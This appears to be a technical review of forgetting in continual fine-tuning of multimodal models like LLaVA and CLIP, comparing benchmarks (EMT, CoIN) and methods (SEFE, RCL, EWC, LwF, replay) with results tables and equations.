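| Before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| Before fine-tuning | Text matching | 46.1 | 68.1 | 44.9 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, projector only | GPT-3.5 | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, projector only | Text matching | 98.0 | 80.9 | 59.0 | 49.3 |
| MNIST, projector and LoRA | GPT-3.5 | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
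| MNIST, projector and LoRA | Text matching | 99.7 | 62.0 | 42.4 | 29.0 |

When answers were scored by text matching, LoRA training on MNIST lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points instead of fifty, and did not lower it on miniImageNet. Training the projector alone even seems to have improved accuracy on the other datasets, perhaps because the tuned model's shorter sentences are easier to match. Text matching is too generous as a test of usefulness, since an answer saying that an aeroplane is 8 can still count as correct. But the results show that the model could still recognise most of what it had recognised before.

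Training on CIFAR-10 did more damage. Accuracy on miniImageNet fell to 6.8% even with text matching, because the model now answered with CIFAR-10's ten class names. It called 95% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship". Its answers still depended on the image, but it no longer used the more specific names.

A little training could also help. One epoch of projector training on CIFAR-100 raised the GPT-3.5 score on CIFAR-10 from 56.7% to 64.5%, and on miniImageNet from 14.1% to 33.9%. After three epochs, the scores had fallen to 31.5% and 22.6%. Zhai and colleagues concluded that brief training improves the alignment between image features and text before the model overfits. With LoRA in the language model, the CIFAR-10 score fell to 3.3% after only one epoch.

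They also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on MNIST. After five epochs, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 95.4% to 11.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. CLIP can only choose answers from the list, so the form of its answers cannot explain this loss.

### CoIN: eight tasks in sequence

EMT covers only classification, and each model trained on a single new dataset. In CoIN, the benchmark by Cheng Chen and colleagues, a model learns eight tasks in turn:

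1. ScienceQA, multiple-choice science questions
2. TextVQA, questions about text in photographs
3. ImageNet, classification with 100 classes
4. GQA, questions that need visual reasoning
5. VizWiz, questions from blind people about their photographs
6. Grounding, locating a described object with a bounding box
7. VQAv2, general questions about photographs
8. OCR-VQA, further questions about text in images

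The training sets range from 12,000 to 165,000 examples, and the model sees each example once. Only the LoRA matrices change, while the image encoder and the original language model weights stay frozen.

The standard test requires the correct answer in the expected form: a letter for ScienceQA, coordinates for grounding, and a word or phrase for the other tasks. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover. The table gives LLaVA's results and a separate score for content, explained below.

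| Task | Exact answer, before training (%) | After its own training | End of sequence | Content score, before training | After its own training | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 49.91 | 82.45 | 21.26 | 93 | 92 | 82 |
| TextVQA | 2.88 | 49.99 | 28.74 | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 96.05 | 10.25 | 69 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA | 2.08 | 56.40 | 36.78 | 64 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz | 0.90 | 55.45 | 32.45 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
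| Grounding | 0.00 | 31.27 | 0.83 | 35 | 58 | 52 |
| VQAv2 | 0.68 | 62.20 | 42.50 | 64 | 75 | 58 |
| OCR-VQA | 0.17 | 57.08 | 57.08 | 66 | 78 | 78 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 62.8 |

LLaVA lost 86 points on ImageNet and 61 on ScienceQA. Backward transfer follows from the changes between the second and third columns of figures:

$$-61.19-21.25-85.80-19.62-23.00-30.44-19.70+0=-261.00$$

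Cheng Chen and colleagues divide this total by all eight tasks, which gives −32.6, while the original definition divides by seven, which gives −37.3. Papers on generative models use both versions, sometimes in the same table.

### Answer form and content

To find out what LLaVA had lost, Cheng Chen and colleagues used another language model, Qwen1.5-32B, to grade each answer's key information from 0 to 10, regardless of form. In one ScienceQA example, LLaVA should have answered "B" but wrote "New Hampshire", the text of option B. Qwen1.5-32B gave this answer a 10, although exact matching counts it as wrong.

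The content score fell much less than exact accuracy. Its changes sum to −87, which divided by eight gives a backward transfer of −10.9. Cheng Chen and colleagues concluded that the models mainly lose the ability to follow instructions about the answer and keep most of the knowledge needed for it.

In the table, learning each task raised exact accuracy by an average of 54 points but the content score by only 8, so most of what LLaVA gained was the required form of answer. On six of the eight tasks, however, the content score at the end was lower than before any training, and on ImageNet it was 14 points lower.

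The loss on ScienceQA looks mostly like a change in the form of the answers. With 80% of the training data, final accuracy was 11.7%, well below the score expected from picking one of four letters at random, so many of the answers cannot have been valid letters. Small changes to the experiment also had a large effect on the exact score. It ended at 60.0% with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and at 54.8% when the instructions were worded in ten different ways, compared with 21.3% originally. The content scores in these three runs were all between 82 and 89.

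*SAME* (2026) attributes much of the early collapse on ScienceQA to capitalisation. TextVQA's answers are mostly in lower case, and after training on them the model stopped following the case-sensitive format that ScienceQA requires. ImageNet's labels are more often capitalised, and training on them partly restored the ScienceQA score without necessarily improving the model's grasp of science. The problem occurred even though the experiment used MoELoRA, which divides a LoRA module into several experts.

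*CRAM* (2026) isolates the effect of answer format by varying it while keeping the visual and semantic content the same. Training on any one format sharply lowered accuracy on the others, although the model learned each format well on its own. The paper also counts the errors that have the right content in the wrong format, and concludes that the model's interference between formats is not caused by losing knowledge about the task.

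### How reliable is the content score?

Subtracting the content score from exact accuracy does not give the share of forgetting due to form, even though Cheng Chen and colleagues describe exact accuracy as the sum of reasoning ability and instruction following. Exact accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, whereas the grader gives partial credit. It gave "Car" 8 out of 10 when the correct label was "Pickup". A model that could no longer tell one kind of vehicle from another might therefore keep most of its content score, so the drop of 10.9 may understate the loss of detail.

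As a check, GPT-4 graded the same answers and AI researchers graded a random sample. Backward transfer was −11.5 using GPT-4's grades and −8.1 using the human grades, close to the −10.9 using Qwen's. But the grades differed widely on ImageNet, the task with the largest content loss. After the full sequence, its score had fallen by 42 points using Qwen's grades, 31 using GPT-4's and 13 using the human grades.

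Wrong answers on ImageNet are hard to interpret because a model can forget either the knowledge being tested or the expected form of the answer. The instruction asks for a word or phrase without listing the 100 classes, so a model has to remember which names the dataset uses. A model that answers "car" for a pickup may have forgotten what a pickup looks like, or only that the test expects the more specific word. The same ambiguity applies to the French bulldogs that models came to label "dog" in EMT.

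MiniGPT-v2, a second generative model in the study, scored 0% on grounding by the exact test throughout, but its content score, assigned by a language model, was 91 after training on the task and 94 at the end of the sequence. Either its boxes were right but in a notation the exact test could not parse, or the language model judged coordinates poorly.

MiniGPT-v2 showed no net forgetting, with backward transfer of +6.0 for exact answers and zero for content. This is weak evidence that generative models can avoid forgetting, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Its exact accuracy just after each task averaged only 20%, compared with 61% for LLaVA, and was 7% on ImageNet. Cheng Chen and colleagues suggest that they trained it on too few examples.

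LLaVA's starting point probably made its loss of answer format look worse. According to the later SEFE paper, CoIN used a version of LLaVA that had not been instruction-tuned, which explains how it could begin with 0.3% exact accuracy on ImageNet but a content score of 69. Each task had to teach the model an answer format almost from scratch, and the next task could easily replace it. Qwen-VL, which began with an average exact accuracy of 34%, forgot about half as much, with backward transfer of −16.9 for exact answers and −3.3 for content. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that CoIN's LLaVA figures should not be applied directly to an instruction-tuned assistant.

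Prompt format can have a similar effect in text-only models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tested language models after further training on a narrow domain. They seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given chat-style prompts, largely because they wrote code in which the answer was hard to find. The measured forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples.

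*MLLM-CTBench* (2025) evaluates a multimodal model's written reasoning steps as well as its final answer, and attributes forgetting mainly to a loss of knowledge in those steps rather than a failure to answer in the required form. CoIN's contrary finding could also be true, because its tasks require short answers in several formats, which makes errors of form common, while written reasoning leaves more room for errors of content.

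### SEFE: superficial and essential forgetting

*SEFE* (Jinpeng Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025; a different Chen led CoIN) named the two kinds of loss and proposed a separate remedy for each. In superficial forgetting, the model stops answering in the expected form after later training, which makes the answer unusable even though the model may still have the knowledge. In essential forgetting, the answer has the right form but the wrong content.

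They argue that superficial forgetting, where the model answers in the wrong format, can hide lost knowledge. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a bounding box, no grader can tell whether it knew the answer. They therefore correct the answer format first and then measure what knowledge is still missing.

Each CoIN task uses a single question format, so Answer Style Diversification (ASD), a remedy for superficial forgetting, rewrites a fifth of each training set into four other formats. The total number of examples stays the same. For a dataset of short answers, the new formats are yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, requests for an explanation of about 20 words, and requests for one of about 50 words, each making up 5% of the examples. Each format has its own fixed instruction.

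Another generative model, InternVL2-26B, does most of the rewriting. Each yes/no question it writes gives a possible answer and asks whether that answer is correct. Half of these answers are correct, and the rest are plausible but wrong. The wrong answers come from the list of class names for ImageNet, and for grounding they are random boxes that overlap too little with the true box to count as correct.

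The remedy for essential forgetting, RegLoRA, limits changes to selected weights. After each task it merges the LoRA module into the model and computes the weight change $\Delta W_i=B_iA_i$. It marks the 2% of entries with the largest absolute values in a mask $R_i$, which is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. While the model learns task $j$, a penalty discourages any further change at the marked positions:

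$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\sum_{a,b}R_i^{ab}\left|\Delta W_j^{ab}\right|$$

Here $a$ and $b$ index the rows and columns. Suppose the first task changed four weights by 0.90, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02, and the mask marks only the first weight. If the second task changes them by 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty is $0.3\lambda$, and the changes to the other three weights are not penalized. Unlike EWC, RegLoRA measures a weight's importance only by how much it changed.

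Jinpeng Chen and colleagues tested both remedies on CoIN with exact answers.

| Exact answers at end of sequence (%) | LoRA | LoRA with ASD | LoRA with ASD and RegLoRA (SEFE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 54.1 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| TextVQA | 44.6 | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| ImageNet | 41.3 | 39.3 | 83.1 |
| GQA | 47.6 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| VizWiz | 20.8 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Grounding | 0.9 | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| VQAv2 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
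| OCR-VQA | 64.3 | 47.8 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 41.6 | 47.9 | 58.6 |
| Backward transfer, divided by eight | −28.6 | −20.3 | −10.5 |

ASD raised accuracy on ScienceQA by 20 points and on VizWiz by 30, but did not improve it on ImageNet. Adding RegLoRA raised ImageNet accuracy by 44 points. This agrees with CoIN's content scores, in which ImageNet accounted for nearly half of the total loss. ASD also lowered accuracy on OCR-VQA by 16 points, which cannot be forgetting because OCR-VQA is the last task.

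The separate roles of ASD and RegLoRA are less clear than their names suggest. The ablation tests RegLoRA only in combination with ASD, so it does not show the effect of RegLoRA alone. O-LoRA, an earlier method that keeps the weight changes for different tasks orthogonal, scored 75.4% on ScienceQA and 71.9% on ImageNet at the end of training, with unchanged training data. Limiting weight changes can therefore preserve the form of answers as well as their content.

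Penalising only the marked 2% of entries worked somewhat better than penalising all of them. Backward transfer was −10.5 for SEFE, −13.1 with the penalty on every entry, and −20.3 for ASD alone. Applying the penalty to entries of $A$ and $B$ instead of their product brought almost no improvement. A single entry of $A$ affects many weights at once, so penalising it is a poor way to protect any particular weight.

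Plain LoRA also scored much higher here than in CoIN, although both studies trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on the same tasks in the same order. Its final score was 54.1% instead of 21.3% on ScienceQA, and 41.3% instead of 10.3% on ImageNet. Training settings evidently matter a great deal, so a method's score should be compared only with baselines from the same paper.

### Right answers from different evidence

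The exact test and the content score measure only a model's answers. Qianyu Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, studied what those answers depend on. Asked for the colour of a stop sign, a model may use the photograph or rely on a learned association between stop signs and red, their usual colour. If later training shifts it from using the photograph to relying on the association, its accuracy may stay the same until it is shown a sign of another colour.

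Their measurement divides an input into channels, such as the image, the words of the question, recognised text, document text and chart elements. It then suppresses one channel at a time, for instance by masking parts of the image or deleting recognised text, and records how much the model's behaviour changes. For channel $m$, let $x_{-m}$ be the input with that channel suppressed and $y$ the correct answer. The sensitivity is

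$$\Delta_m=D_m+\beta\,\max\left(0,\;\ell(y\mid x_{-m})-\ell(y\mid x)\right)$$

where $D_m$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities with and without the channel, averaged over the answer, and $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer. The researchers set $\beta=1$ and average over several ways of suppressing the channel. A further step turns the sensitivities into shares that sum to one:

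$$r_m=\frac{e^{\Delta_m/0.5}}{\sum_n e^{\Delta_n/0.5}}$$

Suppose a model's sensitivities are 1 for the image, 2 for recognised text and 0.5 for the question. The shares are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, so the answer depends mainly on the recognised text. If later training swaps the last two sensitivities, the question's share rises to 0.84, even if the answer is still correct.

Three measures summarise such changes. Reliance drift is the difference between the shares just after a task and those at the end of the sequence, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. In the example it is 0.44, using natural logarithms. The flip rate is the percentage, among examples answered correctly both times, whose most important channel changed. The hidden forgetting rate is the percentage of earlier tasks on which accuracy fell by no more than 2 points but average drift was at least 0.20.

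Qianyu Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight question-answering tasks: ScienceQA, GQA, VQAv2, OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge), TextVQA, OCR-VQA, ChartQA and DocVQA (questions about scanned documents).

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Reliance drift | Flip rate (%) | Hidden forgetting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 48.5 | 0.291 | 42.0 | 61.5 |
| Distillation from the previous model | 50.9 | 0.250 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
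| SEFE | 59.4 | 0.173 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| RCL | 64.1 | 0.106 | 14.8 | 12.9 |

With plain LoRA, the main source of evidence changed for 42% of the examples that the model still answered correctly. Distillation reduced this share only to 36%. A new model can match the old model's outputs on complete inputs while relying on different evidence.

Many of the changes were towards the wording of the question. With distillation, 28% of the correctly answered examples switched from another channel to the question's wording. Hidden forgetting was also more common when the answer was easy to guess from the question alone. For plain LoRA, the rate was 78% on these examples and 44% on those that were hard to guess.

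The paper proposes reliance-constrained continual learning (RCL) as a remedy. While the model learns a new task, RCL suppresses channels in the new examples and penalises differences between the current model's shares and those of the previous model. It combines this with ordinary distillation and a small penalty on changes to the adapter weights. The penalty on shares has less weight when the previous model had low confidence in its answer or when suppressing any channel barely changed its output. Training takes 1.56 times as long as with plain LoRA, but the finished model runs at the same speed.

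Without the penalty on shares, the hidden forgetting rate rose from 12.9% to 30.4%, and final accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.7%. RCL also kept the hidden forgetting rate low in two other models, at 11.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 11.8% for InternVL-Chat-7B.

RCL trains the model to keep the same shares that the evaluation measures, so its low drift partly follows from its training objective. As an independent check, the researchers also ranked the channels with a gradient-based method. Its rank correlation with the suppression method was 0.48 for plain LoRA and 0.67 for RCL. The measure therefore captures something real but is far from exact.

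Some of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. In a pilot study, 66% of the test groups showed small accuracy loss and large drift under distillation, compared with 14% under plain LoRA. In the main experiment, however, distillation had the lower hidden forgetting rate. The pilot measured drift differently and used smaller groups of examples, which may explain the reversal, but it remains unclear whether distillation makes hidden forgetting more or less common. The paper also defines backward transfer by dividing by the number of earlier tasks, but the figure it lists for CoIN, −32.6, comes from dividing by eight. Its appendix contains several paragraphs about an unrelated method. Another group therefore needs to confirm the exact figures.

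A change in the evidence a model uses is not always harmful. Qianyu Chen and colleagues inspected the 300 correctly answered examples with the highest drift under RCL. In 28% of them, more than one channel supported the answer, such as a shop's sign and the goods in its window. In another 10%, the earlier model already relied on a shortcut, which would have remained if its use of evidence had been preserved.

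## Why methods built for contrastive encoders do not carry over directly

Methods built for CLIP protect its image and text vectors, or the match between them. A generative multimodal model never compares two such vectors, and it can also forget the required answer format.

Published tests of Mod-X, ZSCL or MoE-Adapters on a LLaVA-style model are hard to find. Researchers have instead tested the general methods behind them, mainly EWC, LwF, replay and separate modules. The argument that the CLIP methods do not transfer therefore rests partly on differences in how the two kinds of model are built. The last column of the table shows which of these differences also have experimental support.

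| | CLIP | LLaVA-style model | CLIP methods affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output that a teacher can pass on | One similarity for each image and text | Probabilities for each token of an answer | Mod-X, ZSCL, GIFT | Structure |
| Place of the alignment | Output vectors of two encoders | Image encoder, projector and language layers | CGIL and others that rely on a frozen encoder | Tested |
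| Possible answers | A list of class sentences | Any sequence of tokens | RAIL, class prototypes | Structure |
| Clue to the task | The image | The image and the instruction | MoE-Adapters' selector | Mostly structure |
| Answer format | Fixed by the list | Learned, so training can change it | All | Tested |

### No similarity matrix to preserve

Mod-X and ZSCL train a model to copy a teacher's image-text similarity matrix, which LLaVA does not compute. One could build a substitute from the probability LLaVA assigns to each text given each image, but this would take far more computation. For 64 images and 64 texts, CLIP encodes 128 items and fills the matrix with dot products, whereas LLaVA's language model would have to process all 4,096 image-text pairs.

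The closest practical equivalent is token-level distillation. It matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position in an answer of $L$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{w\in V}\bar p\left(w\mid X_v,X_{\text{instruct}},x_{<i}\right)\log p\left(w\mid X_v,X_{\text{instruct}},x_{<i}\right)$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, $\bar p$ is the teacher's probability for token $w$, and $p$ is the current model's. With 1,000 class texts, distillation in CLIP matches 1,000 numbers per image. With a 200-token answer and a 32,000-token vocabulary, the token-level loss matches 6.4 million numbers. Storing the teacher's output for 100 such answers takes 1.28 GB at two bytes per number.

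The alternative is to run the teacher during training, which means keeping a second large model in memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight. LoRA reduces the extra memory because the teacher and student can share the frozen weights, but every example still needs an extra pass through the network. One-word answers require much less computation than long ones.

Covering the alternative answers is a harder problem than limiting compute. A row of CLIP's similarity matrix contains a score for every listed alternative, whereas the token-level loss is computed along a single answer. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "cat" 0.4. If the training answer begins with "dog", the later terms compare only what the two models would generate after "dog", so the loss does not measure how they would differ after "cat".

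The choice of inputs also limits what distillation preserves. LwF uses only inputs from the current task, a weakness that *AIM* (2026) also notes in continual visual question answering. In LLaVA, those inputs include the instruction, so distilling on requests for bounding boxes does little to preserve the answers to multiple-choice questions. ZSCL's reference images and sentences did not need to match, but a generative model needs an instruction that makes sense for the image and an answer to that instruction.

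*Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) replaces the missing list of texts for a generative question-answering model with the distinct answers in the replay memory, and scores each one as a complete sequence. This is practical for short answers that recur, such as colours and numbers. However, it requires stored examples and would not suit captions or explanations, which rarely repeat word for word.

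### Alignment spread over several modules

CGIL and RAIL freeze CLIP's image encoder, so the vectors or statistics they store remain valid. In LLaVA, the projector and language layers can change how they use the encoder's output even when the encoder is frozen. CoIN kept the encoder frozen and still found severe forgetting.

In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), He, Guo and colleagues froze even more of the model. They froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only the connection between them. In the models they used, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, this connection is made through a Q-Former, a small transformer that turns image features into a fixed number of visual tokens. After five tasks in sequence, scores on the earlier tasks had still fallen by an average of 49 points, so changes to the connecting module alone can cause severe forgetting.

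Giving each task its own adapter doesn't solve the problem if the adapters share a part that keeps changing. Suppose a rank-1 LoRA module has a separate $B$ for each task but shares $A$ across tasks. With $A=(1,0)$, $B_1=2$ for the first task, and input $x=(1,1)^\top$, the module's output $B_1Ax$ is 2. If a later task changes $A$ to $(0.5,0)$, the first task's output for the same input drops to 1, even though $B_1$ has not changed.

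*Enhancing Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with BranchLoRA* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds LoRA modules with a shared $A$ and several $B$ matrices to LLaVA-1.5, gives each task its own router, and freezes the most used $B$ matrices after each task. A selector picks the router for each test input and was right 95.8% of the time on average. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 96.5% just after training on it to 24.6% at the end of CoIN's eight tasks. Routing errors are too rare to explain most of that loss. It more likely came from later tasks changing the shared $A$, the unfrozen $B$ matrices and the projector, which all remained trainable.

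*Progressive Multimodal Alignment for Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) also suggests that protecting the language model is not enough. It adds a multimodal alignment method to DISCO, which works on the language model. When LLaVA-1.5 learned five specialist subjects in turn, from remote sensing to finance, the addition raised its mean final score from 59.2 to 62.6 and improved backward transfer from −5.4 to −3.7.

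### Classifiers that need a fixed list of labels

RAIL's classifier has one column of weights per class, and CGIL fits one distribution of image vectors per class. Open-ended answers are too numerous to treat as classes, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences.

One could instead treat each next token as a class. A ridge regression on RAIL's 15,000 random features would then need 480 million weights, which is large but feasible. RAIL's guarantee of an exact update would hold only if the features never changed, so all the layers below the output would have to stay frozen. The model could then learn a new task only by reweighting what those layers already compute. This argument is based on the method's structure, and an experiment might find that such a classifier works well for some tasks.

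Older methods can be applied to question answering when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. *Regularizing modality contribution drift* also runs EWC, LwF and iCaRL on questions about videos with sound, using lists of 2,135 and 40 answers. The obstacle for class-based methods is therefore open-ended answers rather than the combination of images and questions.

### One image, many instructions

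The selector that Yu and colleagues built for MoE-Adapters identifies the task from the image alone. This makes sense for CLIP, where an aircraft photograph usually belongs to the aircraft task. But in CoIN, the grounding task and VQAv2 both use photographs from COCO. The same street scene might come with a request for the coordinates of a bus or a question about the weather. The selector would receive identical features in both cases and choose the same adapter, whatever its threshold.

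Selectors for generative models therefore tend to use the text as well. BranchLoRA learns two keys for each task, one close to the task's image vectors and one close to its text vectors. He et al. used a similar pair of keys to choose a task-specific projection layer. Their selector was right for 99.9% of inputs from Flickr30K, 99.5% from OCR-VQA and 95.6% from TextCaps, a set of captions that mention written text. It was much less accurate on the two general question-answering sets, at 58.1% on VQAv2 and 68.3% on GQA.

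Most of these errors probably did little harm, because VQAv2 and GQA ask similar questions about similar photographs. When He and colleagues supplied the correct task, the score rose only from 66.0 to 70.1 on VQAv2 and from 50.5 to 53.2 on GQA. Neither study reports a selector that uses the image alone, so they don't show how much adding text helps.

### Features that survive while the answer format changes

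Methods for CLIP do not protect the answer format, which can change even when the image features do not. For example, He et al. first trained a model to caption Flickr30K photographs. After further training on TextCaps, it tended to describe writing on objects even when the picture contained none. After training on VQAv2, where the answers are short, its captions became shorter. The descriptions were otherwise still roughly correct.

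The image encoder and the language model were both frozen, so this change must have come from the module connecting them. A generative model's answer format can therefore change even when its language layers do not. Protecting the language model alone may fail to preserve the format, just as protecting the image encoder does.

### EWC and LwF on LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues ran EWC and LwF on CoIN with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The table gives exact accuracy, averaged over the eight tasks except in the last column. Backward transfer is the total change divided by eight.

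| Method | Just after each task (%) | End of sequence (%) | Backward transfer | ImageNet at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.4 | 28.7 | −32.6 | 10.3 |
| LwF | 57.4 | 30.4 | −27.0 | 12.6 |
| EWC | 60.4 | 32.9 | −27.5 | 11.6 |
| MoELoRA, original figures | 63.0 | 37.1 | −25.9 | 10.5 |
| MoELoRA, rerun | 60.6 | 33.7 | −26.8 | 4.9 |
| BranchLoRA | 65.2 | 44.2 | −21.0 | 24.6 |

Both methods reduced forgetting by about five points, but neither preserved performance on ImageNet. Part of LwF's improvement came from learning less. It reached only 41.3% on VQAv2, compared with 62.2% for plain LoRA, so its score had less room to fall during training on the last task.

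These results are weak evidence of how well the two methods could work, because Zhang and colleagues applied them lightly. For EWC, they estimated the importance of each weight from 1,000 examples per task. For LwF, they stored the old model's outputs for 100 examples per task, although CoIN's ImageNet task has 129,000 for training. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 in both cases, while He and colleagues weighted theirs by 100 million. The two weights are not directly comparable, since the best value depends on how a study computes importance, but they show how little researchers agree on a fair setting.

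Zhang and colleagues ran EWC and LwF themselves but took the plain LoRA figures from the CoIN paper. When they reran MoELoRA, it scored 3.4 points below the published figure, a difference almost as large as EWC's 4.2-point gain over plain LoRA. They did not rerun plain LoRA, so the benefit of EWC is uncertain.

EWC may also have a more basic flaw. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analysed the last layer of a classifier. For the weights $w_k$ that produce the score $z_k$ of class $k$, EWC's importance is

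$$F_{w_k}=\mathbb{E}\left[(p_k-y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the first factor is 0.16. At 0.99 it is only 0.0001. EWC thus assigns little importance to exactly those weights that support confident, correct answers.

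Their remedy reverses the sign of all class scores while computing importance. A confidently recognised class then gets a probability near zero, which keeps the factor near 1. In a test on ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words together, the remedy raised mean final accuracy over four sequential tasks from 43.0% with ordinary EWC to 52.6%. ViLT is not a LLaVA-style model, so this does not show that the remedy works for generated answers. The flaw could easily matter for LLaVA, though, since it answers about 96% of the ImageNet questions correctly just after training on them.

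*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models learn new facts. Replay and MoELoRA preserved existing abilities best. LwF helped modestly in some areas, while EWC did worse than full fine-tuning and plain LoRA on 16 kinds of task, including recognising celebrities and comparing attributes. Replay was also the only method to beat the original model on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. The paper suggests that LLaVA's original training data included related material, so this result may not extend to abilities missing from the replayed data.

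### Replay and new modules compared with regularisation

He et al. compared the main families of continual learning methods on two models, each trained on a sequence of tasks. They trained BLIP-2, which had previously learned only to align images with text, on Flickr30K, TextCaps, VQAv2, OCR-VQA and GQA in turn. They trained InstructBLIP, which had already learned many tasks together from instructions, on Flickr30K, VizWiz, TextVQA and GQA. They also tested InstructBLIP on the tasks it had learned before the sequence.

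A-GEM corrects the direction of each update, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method does. A-GEM and simple replay both stored 1% of each dataset. EProj, the researchers' own method, trains a new projection layer for each task and freezes everything else. The scores combine accuracy with caption quality, which can exceed 100. Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier score.

| Method | BLIP-2, final score | BLIP-2, forgetting | InstructBLIP, final score | InstructBLIP, forgetting |
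|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 45.6 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 21.1 |
| EWC | 58.8 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC with task similarity | 59.0 | 23.2 | 71.5 | 5.8 |
| A-GEM | 77.6 | 9.0 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| Simple replay | 80.9 | 4.8 | 72.0 | 7.0 |
| EProj | 80.7 | 1.7 | 73.0 | 2.7 |

Replay and EProj worked whether training started from BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP. The regularisation method EWC finished 22 points behind replay with BLIP-2, but only two points behind with InstructBLIP. He and colleagues found that, with BLIP-2, regularisation left the final model no better on the old tasks than before training. They concluded that regularisation works well only if the model has first learned several tasks together.

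The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. EWC removed 48% of the forgetting with BLIP-2 and 61% with InstructBLIP, so its relative effect was fairly similar. The amount of forgetting without EWC differed more between the two models. The two sequences also contain different tasks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the starting model.

A second experiment trained both models on the InstructBLIP sequence without any protection against forgetting. Average forgetting on the newly learned tasks was 41.9 points for BLIP-2 and 23.9 for InstructBLIP. Most of the difference came from Flickr30K captions, where BLIP-2 ended at 33.4 and InstructBLIP at 79.9. On VizWiz, they ended at 21.4 and 21.5. The three later tasks in the sequence all require short answers, so InstructBLIP's earlier joint training seems mainly to have helped it keep writing full captions when asked.

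He and colleagues' variant of EWC takes advantage of similarities between tasks. For each weight it stores the highest importance $r_k^{\max}$ that any task has given it, and remembers which task that was. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\sum_k\left(1-s_k\right)r_k^{\max}\left(\theta_k-\bar\theta_k\right)^2$$

where $\bar\theta_k$ is the old value of the weight and $s_k$ is the similarity between the new task and the remembered one. A similarity of 0.8 reduces the penalty to a fifth, so related tasks can reuse the same weights. The similarity takes account of the datasets' images, instructions and answers. A version for CLIP could have done without the instructions.

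### Language ability lost while learning to see

Turning a language model into a multimodal one can damage its ability to work with text alone. Continual learning methods for CLIP were not designed to prevent this, because CLIP does not start from a general language model. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) cites PaLM-E, a family of multimodal models from Google. The 12-billion-parameter version lost 87% of its performance on language generation, and the 562-billion-parameter version lost 3.9%.

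Srivastava and colleagues applied LLaVA's training procedure to nine language models. Language ability fell in five of them and rose in four. The losses were concentrated in Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, where accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points. Accuracy rose slightly on four tests of language understanding.

They then compared five approaches. The first was LLaVA's normal training. The second trained LoRA modules and merged them into the language model after each task. The third, soft targets, was adapted from image classification. It lowered the target probability of the correct token from 1 to $1-\alpha$ and spread $\alpha$ evenly over the other tokens. The fourth, replay, stored 1% of the examples from earlier vision-language tasks. The fifth, mSGM, combined LoRA with soft targets.

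One experiment trained a language model with 160 million parameters on all the vision-language data at once, and a second trained a model with 410 million parameters on the data in four groups. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of several accuracies, so one very low accuracy brings it close to zero. Language loss is in points, and lower is better.

| Method | All data at once: vision-language score | All data at once: language loss | In sequence: vision-language score | In sequence: language loss |
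|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal LLaVA training | 5.29 | 7.83 | 0.48 | 7.70 |
| Soft targets | 10.57 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 10.90 |
| LoRA | 2.42 | 1.69 | 9.59 | 4.36 |
| mSGM | 3.36 | 2.68 | 0.32 | 6.32 |
| Replay | – | – | 3.55 | 7.65 |
| mSGM with replay | – | – | 10.21 | 2.77 |

Soft targets gave the best balance when the model learned all the tasks at once. They doubled the vision-language score and prevented almost two thirds of the loss in language ability, although LoRA and mSGM preserved slightly more of that ability. When the model learned the tasks in sequence, soft targets did worse than normal training on both measures. A method that helps a language model learn to use images in a single stage may therefore fail when the model has to learn a series of visual tasks.

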